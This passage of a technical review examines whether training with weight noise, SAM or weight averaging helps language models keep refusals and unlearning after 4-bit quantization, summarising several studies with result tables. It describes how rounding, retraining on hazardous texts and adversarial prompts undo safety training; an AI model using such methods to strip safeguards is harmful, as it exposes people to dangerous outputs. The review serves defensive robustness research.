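Matching the noise to the rounding error is worthwhile only if a model trained under that noise performs better after quantization. Researchers have tested this mostly on ordinary language ability, which is easy to measure because perplexity can be computed without a judge or harmful requests. Some experiments lack a copy trained the same way without noise, so they can't separate the effect of the noise from that of the extra training.

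### Early experiments

In 2020, *Training with Quantization Noise for Extreme Model Compression* introduced Quant-Noise, the variant of fake quantization that rounds only a random fraction of the weights at each step. The noise is ordinary rounding error, and only the choice of weights is random. The researchers trained a 16-layer transformer on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured its perplexity after compression. The uncompressed model had a perplexity of 18.3.

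| Compression | No preparation | Fake quantization of all weights | Quant-Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit rounding | 39.4 | 34.1 | 21.8 |
| 8-bit rounding | 19.6 | 21.0 | 18.7 |
| Product quantization, 25 times smaller | 25.2 | 41.2 | 20.7 |

The 4-bit losses were large partly because the quantizer used a single rounding step for each matrix, and one outlier can inflate that step. Product quantization instead replaces short blocks of weights with the closest entries in a small shared table. The training noise for that row set random blocks to zero, which does not imitate this replacement, yet the model withstood the real quantizer much better. Crude noise can evidently be enough when the compression is severe.

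Refusal training usually starts from a finished model, so it matters whether noise still helps at that stage. A model trained without Quant-Noise, then for ten more epochs with it, had a perplexity of 20.9 after product quantization, almost as good as the 20.7 of a model trained with it throughout. However, ten epochs on a corpus of about 100 million words is far more training than a refusal run of 60 updates.

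A year later, *Differentiable Model Compression via Pseudo Quantization Noise* replaced the simulated rounding with independent random noise on every weight. Its method, DiffQ, also learns how many bits to give each group of weights. After real rounding to an average of just under 4 bits per weight, a similar transformer had a perplexity of 18.6, compared with 18.1 before compression. Ordinary 4-bit fake quantization gave 29.9, but a refined version that also learns the rounding step gave 18.9. Noise training clearly beat the ordinary version but only about matched the refined one, even though it could give more bits to the groups of weights that mattered most.

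DiffQ used Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of half a rounding step, about 1.7 times the matched value of Δ/√12, because the researchers found that it made models more robust than uniform noise did. When two layers shared a weight matrix, separate noise draws made the results significantly worse, so both layers must receive the same draw.

These experiments trained language models from scratch, at a scale that is now small. *Gaussian Weight Sampling for Scalable, Efficient and Stable Pseudo-Quantization Training* later pretrained models with up to 1 billion weights under noise. Their loss was close to or below that of ordinary training, and training was as little as 1.4 per cent slower. This suggests that noise does little harm to the full-precision model, but it is little evidence of how well the model would work after quantization.

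### Noise on the most sensitive weights

Wang and Yang's method, Noise Perturbation Fine-tuning (NPFT), starts from an already trained model. It trains low-rank adapters on a small sample of C4, a collection of web pages, while adding noise to only the most sensitive 0.05 to 0.5 per cent of the weights. Wang and Yang then quantized the models with standard methods and measured perplexity on C4 and WikiText.

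| Model and 4-bit quantizer | C4, unquantized original | C4, quantized | C4, noise-trained and quantized | WikiText, quantized | WikiText, noise-trained and quantized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, round-to-nearest | 14.72 | 24.68 | 21.74 | 48.19 | 36.30 |
| OPT-1.3B, GPTQ | 14.72 | 16.97 | 15.57 | 15.47 | 15.50 |
| OPT-2.7B, round-to-nearest | 13.17 | 17.52 | 16.58 | 16.92 | 16.32 |
| Llama 2 7B, round-to-nearest | 6.97 | 7.72 | 7.42 | 6.12 | 6.08 |
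| Llama 2 7B, GPTQ | 6.97 | 7.42 | 7.40 | 5.90 | 5.94 |

With round-to-nearest, noise training lowered OPT-1.3B's perplexity on C4 by 2.94, although the paper's text gives 3.69. The reduction of 2.94 undoes about 30 per cent of the damage from rounding, so the noise-trained copy is still far worse than the original. At 3 bits, noise training did not make round-to-nearest usable. OPT-1.3B's perplexity was infinite with and without it, and Llama 2 7B's fell only from 404 to 224.

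The comparison does not include a model fine-tuned on the same text without noise. With GPTQ, noise training lowered perplexity on C4, the source of the training text, but not on WikiText. A model that had merely adapted to C4 would show the same pattern. Adaptation is less likely to explain the large WikiText gain with round-to-nearest. OPT-1.3B also reached a similar perplexity on C4, between 22.1 and 22.6, when it was fine-tuned on Wikipedia or newspaper text instead. The noise therefore probably helped against round-to-nearest, but the evidence that it helped against GPTQ is weak.

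The strength of the noise is also unclear because, as noted earlier, it spans one rounding step in the derivation but a channel's whole range in the pseudocode. For a row of about 2,000 normally distributed weights, the pseudocode would give noise with about twice the standard deviation of the weights themselves. Taken literally, the pseudocode also adds noise to every weight in any channel that contains a sensitive one. Readers cannot use the results to choose σ without knowing which version the experiments ran.

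The shape of the noise made little difference, roughly as the curvature approximation predicts. On C4, perplexity was 21.74 with uniform noise, 22.09 with Gaussian noise and 23.18 with Laplace noise, which has more extreme values. On WikiText, Gaussian noise did best.

Wang and Yang also compared their method with EfficientQAT, which trains a model against the rounding of one chosen format. For Llama 2 7B on WikiText, EfficientQAT reached a perplexity of 5.53 at 4 bits and 5.81 at 3 bits, while noise training reached 5.60 and 6.12. Noise training took about one hour in total for both formats, and EfficientQAT took 4.8 hours for each. But nearly all of the noise-trained model's good perplexity came from its quantizer, SqueezeLLM, which uses unevenly spaced values and reached 5.62 and 6.18 without any noise training.

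### Noise on attention scores

*Jacobian-guided Noise Injection for Quantization Robustness in Large Language Models* includes the control that NPFT lacks. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B on Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers, once with noise and once without. However, they added the noise to attention scores, not to the weights. These scores determine how much a model draws on each earlier token, and the softmax function converts them into shares p that add up to one.

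The size of the noise depends on how easily a change in the scores changes the shares. The measure is the length of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the shares with respect to the scores:

‖J‖² = Σp² − 2Σp³ + (Σp²)².

The length is zero if all the attention goes to one token, 0.5 if two tokens share it equally, and 0.3 if ten do. The standard deviation of the noise is half the average length across examples and attention heads. Training therefore disturbs attention most where it is split between a few tokens. The program recalculates the noise scale every 100 steps.

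The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. The last two columns show how much accuracy the model loses when its weights go from 8 bits to 4 with AWQ and GPTQ, or from 6 bits to 4 with SpinQuant, a quantizer that rotates the weights and activations to spread out extreme values.

| Model and quantizer | 4-bit accuracy, no noise | 4-bit accuracy, noise | Points lost from finer weights, no noise | Points lost from finer weights, noise |
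|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, AWQ | 66.65 | 67.35 | −0.03 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GPTQ | 64.81 | 66.36 | 1.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, SpinQuant | 64.48 | 65.17 | 1.47 | 1.55 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, AWQ | 67.80 | 67.48 | 0.04 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, GPTQ | 66.65 | 66.11 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, SpinQuant | 67.35 | 65.66 | 0.31 | 1.79 |

Noise training raised Llama's 4-bit accuracy with all three quantizers. With two of them, it raised the accuracy of the higher-precision copies by about as much, so the model had become slightly better overall but no more robust to rounding. Only Llama with GPTQ lost less accuracy at 4 bits after noise training, whereas Qwen lost more with every quantizer. The paper's summary table shows a gain for Qwen with AWQ, but that entry repeats the 8-bit figures, and the detailed results show a small loss. Many differences are under one point and could come from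 ordinary variation between training runs.

Perplexity results were also mixed. With GPTQ, perplexity improved from 37.4 to 31.5 for Llama and from 14.1 to 12.2 for Qwen. With SpinQuant, it worsened for Llama and improved for Qwen. The largest improvement, from 8,121 to 3,281, was for a Qwen copy with 4-bit weights and activations, but that copy was unusable at either perplexity.

The method did much better on SigLIP, an image model. With weights and activations both at 4 bits, noise training raised its accuracy from 51.2 to 60.1 per cent under one quantizer and from 32.5 to 69.8 per cent under another. Attention-score noise probably helps most when the software rounds activations coarsely, because the rounding error reaches the scores directly. The builds that lost the most refusals in Kadadekar's audit had 4-bit weights, so these results are not strong evidence that this method would protect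 refusal.

### Noise drawn from the quantizer's own error

In their July 2026 experiments on image models, Xia and colleagues based the noise on the errors of a simulated quantizer. Every epoch, they measured the mean and variance of those errors in each channel, and at each step they drew Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance.

Their main change concerns the mean. If rounding lowers the weights of a channel slightly on average, noise with that mean pushes training in the same direction at every step, and the weights can drift. To prevent this, they subtract the previous draw from the current one:

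Pₜ = δₜ − δₜ₋₁,

where δₜ is the noise drawn at step t. The two means cancel. If they were −0.002 and the spread of each draw was 0.010, the difference would have a mean of zero and a spread of about 0.014, since the variances add up.

They tested this on ResNet-18, an image classifier, with 2-bit weights and 4-bit activations. Its accuracy after quantization was 76.47 per cent with no noise, 77.01 with noise drawn directly from the error distribution and 77.27 with the subtraction. The subtraction's extra 0.26 points is a small gain. The model scored 77.67 in a second test of what appears to be the same training, so the results vary by more than that gain.

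Cancelling the mean may also be the wrong choice for refusal. The quantizer will still shift the weights systematically, which can lower many refusal margins at once. Training on the differences prepares the model for the spread of the error but not for this shift. Drawing from the full distribution would include the average shift within each channel, though not the exact error on each weight.

Xia and colleagues are among the few to measure curvature directly. Their full method, which adds activation noise and averages the weights over the last 60 epochs, cut the trace of the Hessian from 9,061 to 2,359 and raised accuracy to 78.06 per cent. This supports the link between noise, flatness and robustness to quantization. But weight averaging alone reached 77.22 per cent, about the same as the subtracted noise in the first test.

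Their results on ImageNet also complicate the case for matched noise. The noise was only 5 per cent as strong as the measured error, yet 4-bit accuracy rose by 1.1 points for ResNet-50 and by 6.2 points for the more fragile MobileNet-V2. They gave these models 80 extra epochs of training but did not compare them with models trained for as long without noise, so the noise may not have caused the gains. They also did not test models trained with Adam, the type of optimizer that developers normally use for language models.

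### Collapse at 4 bits after training has converged

Flatness at the end of training may not be enough to preserve language ability after quantization. In *When Flat Minima Fail*, Armstrong (2026) rounded the weights of all 154 public training checkpoints of Pythia-160m, a language model with 160 million weights, to 4 bits in groups of 128. None of the checkpoints was trained with noise. The table shows how much rounding raised perplexity at four points in training.

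| Training step | Full-precision perplexity | Increase from 4-bit rounding | Increase from 8-bit rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40.1 | 6.8% | 0.04% |
| 77,000 | 33.4 | 12.7% | 0.11% |
| 100,000 | 34.0 | 47.0% | 0.20% |
| 143,000 | 35.3 | 517.1% | 0.79% |

Full-precision perplexity stopped improving at step 77,000, and after that the 4-bit copies deteriorated rapidly. Outliers do not explain the change, because the weights' kurtosis, a measure of how extreme the largest values are, fell from about 28 to 3 over the same period. Armstrong concludes that a model can be flat in the ordinary sense, with almost no curvature, and still collapse when rounded to 4 bits.

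This would be strong evidence against the theory behind noise training, but the paper does not report curvature measurements, and its figures are compatible with a rise in curvature. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the reported perplexities imply that at the last checkpoint 4-bit rounding raised the loss by 1.82 and 8-bit rounding raised it by 0.008, a ratio of about 230. A curvature penalty that grows with the square of the rounding step predicts a ratio of up to 289, and somewhat less here because the 8-bit test used a separate step for each row. The 8-bit damage also grew about sevenfold after step 77,000, so the model was not immune at 8 bits, as Armstrong suggests. But the 4-bit damage grew fifteenfold, which a simple quadratic penalty does not explain.

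Other work suggests that flatness helps models tolerate quantization. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) found that learning rate and checkpoint averaging affect how much quantization degrades a model, and that the more robust models converged to flatter minima. *Understanding the Weight Averaging Mechanism in LLM Training for Post-Training Quantization* describes averaging as a trade-off between preserving training progress and withstanding perturbation, one that matters more for coarser quantizers.

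Armstrong also tested whether varying the learning rate would help. Starting from step 70,000, periodic restarts at the highest learning rate widened the 4-bit gap from 12.3 to 16.7 per cent. Short bursts at five times that rate narrowed it from 7.7 to 5.3 per cent in the periods between bursts. However, at the end of the run the full-precision perplexity was 76 with the bursts and 44 without them, and after rounding it would be about 85 and 49. A smaller relative loss is no benefit if the model is much worse to begin with, and the same applies to a noise-trained model that loses fewer refusals when quantized but refuses less at full precision.

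The study covers one small model in pretraining, and it tests learning-rate bursts rather than random weight noise. But it shows that updates can greatly change the result at 4 bits while leaving the full-precision loss unchanged. A test of noise training should therefore give both copies the same number of updates.

### How well the gains transfer

Noise training protects language ability reasonably well against plain rounding. It helps most where the quantizer does the most damage, as with 4-bit rounding of small or early transformers. The gains are usually small, and sometimes absent, with GPTQ, SqueezeLLM and other quantizers that already limit the damage. One likely reason is that calibrated quantizers keep their errors away from the directions that matter for ordinary text. Noise training on ordinary text makes the model less sensitive in those same directions, so it adds little.

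No single kind of noise was best across the experiments, since they used different models and quantizers, but some choices did better in direct comparisons. Scaling the noise by row worked much better than scaling it by column, as described earlier. Adding noise to all layers of OPT-1.3B gave a perplexity of 21.74, which was better than adding it only to the attention layers (24.03) or only to the other layers (23.83). In DiffQ, noise somewhat stronger than the matched value worked well, and the choice between uniform and Gaussian noise mattered little. EfficientQAT's results suggest that simulated rounding is at least as good as random noise when the quantizer is known, but it takes more resources when a developer has to prepare for several formats.

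The comparison should also include weight averaging, which takes no extra passes through the model and matched the effect of noise in one of the tests by Xia and colleagues. If averaging the last few checkpoints of a refusal run protected refusal as well as noise did, the noise would be unnecessary.

### Why better perplexity need not mean better refusal

Noise training reduces curvature in whatever loss it uses. The experiments above computed that loss on web text, encyclopaedia articles or general instructions, and the researchers did not report refusal rates. OPT models are also only pretrained, so they have no refusal training to preserve. Lower sensitivity to rounding on web text does not imply lower sensitivity in the refusal margin, which may depend on different weights.

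A lost refusal would barely change a perplexity score, even if the test text included harmful requests. Suppose one token in 10,000 determines whether the model refuses, and rounding cuts the probability of the refusing token from 88 to 12 per cent. The loss on that token rises by about 2, but the average loss rises by only 0.0002, which would raise a perplexity of 7.40 to about 7.4015. The improvement Wang and Yang measured for Llama 2 7B with GPTQ, from 7.42 to 7.40, is more than ten times as large and still negligible for language ability.

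Benchmark accuracy can also fail to show a loss of refusals. In the attention-noise experiments, the Llama 3.2 3B copy trained without noise scored 66.6 per cent with AWQ at both 8 and 4 bits. In Kadadekar's audit, the refusal rate of a 4-bit AWQ copy of the same base model fell by about 23 percentage points. The two copies had different fine-tuning, though, and phrase search may overstate the loss of refusals.

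Refusal can also improve while perplexity barely changes. Liu and colleagues measured a 4-bit copy of a model before and after 100 steps of refusal fine-tuning. Its perplexity went from 7.98 to 8.04, while its rates of harmful replies fell from around 30 per cent to around 10 per cent.

For the same reasons, noise might still protect refusal from quantization with GPTQ and AWQ, even though it improved perplexity only slightly with these methods. They calibrate on ordinary text, which may leave refusal sensitive to quantization. Adding noise while a model learns to refuse could reduce that sensitivity, and so help refusal more than it helped perplexity.

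## Experiments on safety losses trained under random perturbation

No published experiment appears to add Gaussian or uniform noise to the weights throughout refusal training, update them with ordinary gradients, and then test the model under several real quantizers. Liu and colleagues come closest. They trained models on a safety loss at randomly perturbed weights and quantized the results, but in the noisy steps they estimated the update without backpropagation. Other groups have used weight noise with ordinary gradients, but they did so to remove hazardous knowledge or pretrain a small model, and they did not report quantizing the resulting models.

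### Ten noisy steps after ordinary refusal training

Liu and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most harmful requests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct, and trained each for 100 ordinary steps on 800 examples from the CB-Safety dataset. They then added ten zeroth-order steps, which need only forward passes. One version of these steps perturbed and updated every layer, while the other was limited to the few layers (four in Llama-3) where noise or quantization had raised the safety loss most.

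They sent each model 300 requests from HarmBench and measured harmful compliance in three ways. HarmBench's classifier and Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, each classified every reply as harmful or not. A phrase search counted every reply that lacked a stock refusal. The table gives the attack success rates for Llama-3 in per cent.

| Measure | Format | Released model | After 100 ordinary steps | Plus 10 noisy steps, all layers | Plus 10 noisy steps, selected layers |
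|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | unquantized | 10.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4-bit weights | 21.0 | 9.0 | 6.7 | 9.0 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4-bit weights and activations | 25.7 | 14.7 | 14.0 | 12.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | unquantized | 8.3 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4-bit weights | 18.3 | 8.3 | 5.7 | 7.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4-bit weights and activations | 37.0 | 25.0 | 19.7 | 17.7 |
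| Phrase search | unquantized | 13.3 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 7.7 |
| Phrase search | 4-bit weights | 22.8 | 13.7 | 8.3 | 10.0 |
| Phrase search | 4-bit weights and activations | 41.3 | 31.7 | 33.3 | 27.3 |

Ordinary refusal training provided most of the protection against rounding. Rounding the released model's weights to 4 bits raised its HarmBench rate by 10.3 points, from 10.7 to 21.0 per cent. After 100 steps of ordinary refusal training, the same rounding raised it by only 2.3 points, from 6.7 to 9.0 per cent. This fits the theoretical expectation that any training that widens refusal margins protects them from rounding, whether or not it uses noise.

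The noisy steps added less, and which version did better depended on what was quantized. With 4-bit weights, the selected-layer version left the HarmBench rate at 9.0 per cent, while the all-layer version cut it to 6.7, the same as before quantization. With 4-bit activations as well, the selected-layer version did better on all three measures. People who download quantized models mostly get 4-bit weights with activations at higher precision, and in that setting the simpler all-layer version had the lower rates, although Liu and colleagues present layer selection as an improvement.

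The ten noisy steps added about 13 per cent to the training time. To check whether the benefit came from longer training, Liu and colleagues compared 100 ordinary steps plus ten noisy ones with 110 ordinary steps. The mixed run had a lower average attack success rate under quantization, weight noise and activation noise. The extra steps alone are therefore unlikely to explain the gain, but the comparison does not show that the gain would recur in a second run.

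Ordinary training slightly reduced Llama-3's general ability, raising its perplexity from 8.28 to 9.41 and lowering its average accuracy on 11 tasks from 67.8 to 66.5 per cent. The noisy steps hardly changed either figure. Liu and colleagues did not report how often the models refused harmless requests, so some of the fall in attack success rates could be because the models became more cautious in general.

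### How few requests separate the variants

On the HarmBench classifier, the all-layer version gave 20 harmful replies to 300 requests (6.7 per cent), compared with 27 (9.0 per cent). If the two sets of replies were independent, chance would typically produce a difference of about seven replies. The other measures show larger gains, from 25 to 17 harmful replies with Llama Guard and from 41 to 25 with the phrase search. However, all three measures grade the same replies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate tests would be.

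The all-layer steps also barely changed the model. Llama-3's perplexity went from 9.4069 to 9.4067, and all three attack success rates at full precision stayed the same. Its resistance to random weight noise did not improve either. At the three noise strengths that Liu and colleagues tried, no attack success rate moved by more than 0.4 points, and at the middle strength none moved. These steps should make a model less sensitive to random weight changes, so a real gain in robustness ought to appear in this test first.

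The size of the problem explains why ten steps do so little. Even if each of the 80 examples used in the ten steps had its own random direction, the steps would have explored 80 directions out of billions. The part of the signal that concerns curvature is weaker still. For a random direction v and a small distance β, the estimated gradient is

g = (v · ∇L) v + (β²/6) · D³L[v, v, v] v + …,

where D³L[v, v, v] is the third derivative of the loss L along v. Averaged over many directions, the first term gives the ordinary gradient and the second gives (β²/2) · ∇Tr(H), the gradient of the curvature penalty. With β at 0.001, β²/2 is 0.0000005, and ten steps are far too few to average out the randomness of the first term.

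Liu and colleagues prove that one noisy step lowers the expected gap between the loss under noise and the loss at the exact weights, but their conditions are hard to meet in a large model. The proof assumes that ordinary training has reached a point where the gradient is exactly zero, which is unlikely after 100 steps. It also requires a learning rate below

(1/h) · G² / (G² + 128 d β² K⁴),

where h limits how fast the gradient can change, G is the length of the smoothed loss's gradient, d is the number of weights and K limits how fast the loss can change. For 8 billion weights and β = 0.001, the factor 128dβ² is about a million. If G and K are both 1, the learning rate must be about a million times smaller than it would be without the randomness of the estimate, and a step that small would hardly change the model.

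The experiments with different layer choices show that nearly identical models can differ considerably after quantization. Besides using their own method, Liu and colleagues chose layers with SNIP and WANDA, two existing scores for deciding which weights to delete from a network. At full precision, the three resulting models had perplexities between 9.4227 and 9.4229 and the same attack success rate on every measure. After the weights were rounded to 4 bits, the HarmBench classifier flagged 27 replies as harmful from the model using their own method, 34 from the SNIP model and 41 from the WANDA model. Ordinary training alone had also given 27.

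Liu and colleagues take this spread as evidence that the choice of layers matters. It may, but the three models also behaved almost identically under random weight noise, which suggests that all three updates were tiny. Even a tiny update can push weights across the boundary between two storable values, so the spread may instead come from each model giving a somewhat different 4-bit copy, some of which happen to be safer. The 14-reply spread between these nearly identical models is twice the seven-reply gain from the all-layer steps.

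Hyperparameter choices could add to the problem. The paper lists five values of β and four learning rates for the all-layer version, but does not state which combination produced the reported results or which requests were used to choose it. If the same 300 requests were used for both tuning and testing, the best of up to 20 combinations would look better than a typical one even if the method had no effect.

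The results under activation noise are harder to dismiss. Liu and colleagues added noise to Llama-3's activations at four strengths, and the all-layer steps lowered all three measures at every strength, by 0.7 to 2.6 points. In Qwen2, seven of nine such comparisons favoured the noisy steps. The effect is small and the comparisons overlap, but chance alone would not usually produce such one-sided results.

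### Qwen2, where rounding did little harm

The Qwen2 results can't show much about protection from 4-bit weights, because rounding the released model's weights did not weaken its refusals. Its HarmBench rate was 29.7 per cent at full precision and 27.7 after rounding. Ordinary training reduced these rates to 11.0 and 8.7 per cent. With noisy steps in all layers, the rate after rounding was 7.7 per cent, three replies fewer than with ordinary training. On the other two measures, the noisy steps lowered the rates after rounding from 8.3 to 7.7 per cent and from 11.7 to 10.0.

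Rounding Qwen2's activations to 4 bits as well destroyed the model. The released version's perplexity rose from 7.6 to 3,232, and the three measures disagreed completely. The HarmBench classifier found no harmful replies, Llama Guard rated 72.3 per cent harmful, and the phrase search counted 100 per cent as successful attacks. A model that writes nonsense produces neither usable instructions nor stock refusals. Llama Guard rated 79.3 per cent of the broken model's replies harmful after noisy training, compared with 86.7 per cent after ordinary training alone, but these rates don't measure refusal.

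### How strong the test noise was

Liu and colleagues tested their models with weight noise at σ = 1, 1.5, 2 and 3, which they describe as "absolute" without giving a unit. Weights are typically a few hundredths or less in size, so adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 would destroy the model. Llama-3's perplexity rose only from 8.3 to 10.4, so the unit must be much smaller.

The noise levels in the tests are most plausibly in thousandths, which would make them 0.001 to 0.003. That range includes the 0.0018 matched to 4-bit rounding in the earlier example. Liu and colleagues used training noise β of 0.0001 to 0.003 in their own experiments, and Qwen2.5-7B began to lose abilities at a similar scale in the basin experiments of Chen and colleagues.

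Even this reading doesn't fit all the results. At σ = 2, Qwen2's perplexity is 22.5 in one set of experiments and 12.4 in another, although its perplexity without perturbation was 7.64 in both. The scale probably changed between the two sets, so a developer can't use these results to choose a noise level.

Random noise and rounding also affected Llama-3 differently, with rounding doing much less harm to ordinary language but more to refusal. Noise at σ = 2 raised the released model's perplexity by 12.5 and its HarmBench rate by 6.0 points. Rounding the weights to 4 bits raised perplexity by 0.75 and the HarmBench rate by 10.3 points. Kaya points out that the noise was not matched to a quantizer's error, so the comparison can't show how the two would differ at equal size. It does suggest that the noise strength at which a model's language breaks down is a poor guide to the strength that refusal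 training needs.

Liu and colleagues describe the quantizer only by its bit widths, although the audits showed how much the choice of quantizer can matter. Their selected-layer version also used the quantizer to measure each layer's sensitivity. Its results may not carry over to copies that other people quantize with different tools.

### Noise and SAM in unlearning

Unlearning, or training a model to lose particular knowledge, gives a clearer comparison of random and worst-case weight changes. Fan and colleagues trained the chat model Zephyr-7B for 125 steps to forget biosecurity knowledge. They used negative preference optimization, which treats hazardous text as a rejected answer and lowers its probability.

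Fan and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the model on a few of the hazardous texts, and they averaged the retraining results over five random choices of text. The table shows the percentage of hazardous-knowledge questions the model answered wrongly, so higher is safer. Guessing would give about 75 per cent. The last column shows accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

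| Training | Before retraining | 20 texts, 1 epoch | 40 texts, 1 epoch | 60 texts, 1 epoch | 20 texts, 2 epochs | 20 texts, 3 epochs | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 74 | 57 | 39 | 37 | 40 | 37 | 44 |
| Gaussian weight noise | 74 | 65 | 50 | 41 | 46 | 42 | 41 |
| SAM | 74 | 70 | 50 | 45 | 63 | 59 | 42 |
| Weight averaging | 74 | 69 | 45 | 40 | 61 | 43 | 46 |

Noise helped in every test, but it helped less against the strongest attacks. With 20 texts, its lead over training without smoothing fell from 8 points after one epoch to 5 after three, while SAM's lead grew from 13 points to 22. The model trained with noise also lost the most general knowledge, at 3 points.

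Weight averaging, which starts at step 100 and averages the weights every five steps, resisted retraining on 20 texts at least as well as noise did. Noise was better with 40 texts, and the two were about equal with 60. Averaging also preserved more general knowledge than any other method. These results strengthen the earlier case for including averaging in any test of noise.

SAM protected the model better than random noise did, even though it changed the weights far less. Fan and colleagues set SAM's radius, the length of the whole change across all the weights, to 0.01. For the noise, they searched standard deviations from 0.001 to 0.1, which their formula applies to each weight separately. Over 7 billion weights, even the smallest value gives a change about 84 long, more than 8,000 times as long as SAM's. The theory predicts that a short change in the right direction protects better than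 a much longer random one when the attack follows the gradient.

Smoothing also helped against adversarial prompts, which don't change the weights. Fan and colleagues searched automatically for text that draws out the forgotten knowledge. Under this attack, the models trained with noise and with SAM kept all of their unlearning, while the model without smoothing lost much of it. Fan and colleagues attribute the difference to the first few tokens of a reply, where ordinary unlearning barely changed the model's probabilities and smoothing changed them more. Qi and colleagues found the same weakness in refusal training, which suggests that noise might make refusals deeper.

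None of these experiments tested quantization, against which SAM's advantage may be smaller. Fan and colleagues tried noise with only one unlearning method, and SAM's benefit varied considerably between methods. After one epoch on 20 texts, it was 20 points for a method that directly raises the loss on hazardous text and 3 points for one that scrambles the model's internal representations.

*Downgrade to Upgrade* (2025), the work closest to that of Liu and colleagues, tested whether unlearning with zeroth-order updates withstands weight quantization as well as retraining. Used alone, zeroth-order methods removed knowledge less effectively than gradient-based ones but kept it removed much more reliably. A hybrid that added zeroth-order updates to ordinary unlearning did well at both removing knowledge and keeping it removed. The result supports the idea that training at randomly perturbed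 weights can make a learned behaviour harder to undo, but the behaviour here is a loss of knowledge, and the updates again avoid backpropagation.

Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) use random noise for a different purpose in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*. They add Gaussian noise to the model's hidden representations of harmless questions, not to its weights, so that the model keeps answering correctly when such a question contains a word from the text it was made to forget. The noise protects the harmless answers, not the removal of knowledge.

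### Noise throughout pretraining

Chen and colleagues added weight noise during pretraining in the simplest way, with one random draw and one ordinary backward pass per step. They trained a version of GPT-2 with 127 million weights on web text under Gaussian noise of σ = 0.01, then fine-tuned it without noise on the Alpaca instructions and measured how much of its original ability it had lost.

After 300,000 steps of pretraining, the noise-trained model had a slightly higher loss on web text than an ordinary model, 2.97 compared with 2.94. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the noise-trained model's loss to 3.37 and the ordinary model's to 3.49, so the noise-trained model had forgotten less. The benchmark results were mixed. On a test of common-sense sentence completion, for example, the noise-trained model scored 38.0 per cent before fine-tuning and the ordinary model 40.2 per cent.

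A second experiment, with 40,000 steps, compared noise against SAM and continuous dropout, which multiplies activations by random Gaussian factors during training. Chen and colleagues then disturbed each model in two ways, by adding random noise and by fine-tuning it on web pages from C4. The table gives the loss on the original web text, with the typical change per weight in the column headings.

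| Pretraining method | Undisturbed | Random noise, 0.035 | Fine-tuning, 0.0001 | Fine-tuning, 0.00035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.05 | 7.41 | 4.90 | 8.53 |
| SAM, radius 1 | 3.08 | 5.01 | 3.26 | 8.26 |
| Continuous dropout, σ = 0.4 | 3.23 | 3.72 | 4.23 | 7.60 |
| Weight noise, σ = 0.01 | 3.11 | 3.52 | 3.37 | 6.69 |

Training with weight noise made the model far more resistant to random noise, including noise more than three times as strong as the noise used in training. This method also did best under the larger fine-tuning change. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model's resistance to random noise predicts how well it will keep its abilities during later fine-tuning.

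The reported results support this only in part. Continuous dropout resisted random noise much better than SAM did, but it lost much more of its ability than SAM under the smaller fine-tuning change. SAM also did slightly better than weight noise under that change. The kind of change mattered far more than its size. For the ordinary model, fine-tuning that typically moved each weight by 0.00035 did more damage than random noise a hundred times as large. A test with random noise can therefore mislead when the real disturbance has a particular direction, as rounding error may.

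The experiment provides little evidence about refusal itself. A model with 127 million weights is too small to have useful refusals, and noise during pretraining protects what the model learned at that stage. Models learn to refuse later, so a developer who wanted a wide basin around refusals would probably need to add noise during refusal training as well.

Model size may matter more than either kind of training. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-0.5B had hardly any basin, while the basins of Qwen2.5-32B were nearly twice as wide as those of the 7B version. This fits the audits in which refusal fell most in models with 3 billion weights or fewer. If small models need noise training most, results from 7B and 8B models, including Liu and colleagues', may not show how well it works on them.

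### Worst-case training of refusals

Random noise would be an obvious baseline for studies of worst-case training, since it takes less computation. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) include a baseline labelled "random" in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, but it is not random noise. They applied SAM during preference training on safety data. Once every five updates, they computed the most damaging change to the 1 per cent of neurons most closely linked to safety and trained the model to withstand it. They chose these neurons using a simple classifier trained on the model's activations.

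For comparison, they tried the same procedure on all neurons and on randomly chosen ones. In the second case, only the choice of neurons was random, and they still used the gradient to calculate the most damaging change to them. The table gives the percentage attack success rates for Llama-3-8B, measured with an Nvidia safety classifier.

| Neurons disturbed in training | Requests like the training data | Average over four other benchmarks |
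|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 | 16.9 |
| Randomly chosen | 14.3 | 16.9 |
| All | 13.0 | 15.1 |
| Linked to safety | 13.9 | 14.1 |

Disturbing random neurons made no difference, while disturbing safety-linked neurons helped by about 3 points on unfamiliar requests. Yang and colleagues also report that fewer than 0.5 per cent of neurons, chosen by the same classifier, account for over 80 per cent of the rise in the safety loss under worst-case changes. Random noise on every weight therefore falls mostly on other neurons. This supports concentrating noise on the weights that matter for refusal, but those weights may differ from those a given quantizer disturbs most.

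The paper's headline figures are more impressive but overstate the effect of the worst-case step. On HarmBench, scored by a different judge, Llama-3-8B's attack success rate was 41.0 per cent after standard preference training and 0.5 per cent after the paper's method. But an objective designed for unreliable preference data reduced it to 2.0 per cent without the worst-case step, and the paper's best results appear to build on that objective. Training also took about twice as long, 89 minutes instead of 46.

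Yang and colleagues tested their method on unfamiliar requests and with mislabelled training data. The loss's largest curvature was 6.2 with their method, compared with 15.0 after standard preference training. According to the curvature approximation, a flatter safety loss should help against rounding, but nobody seems to have quantized these models to check.

### What a direct test would need

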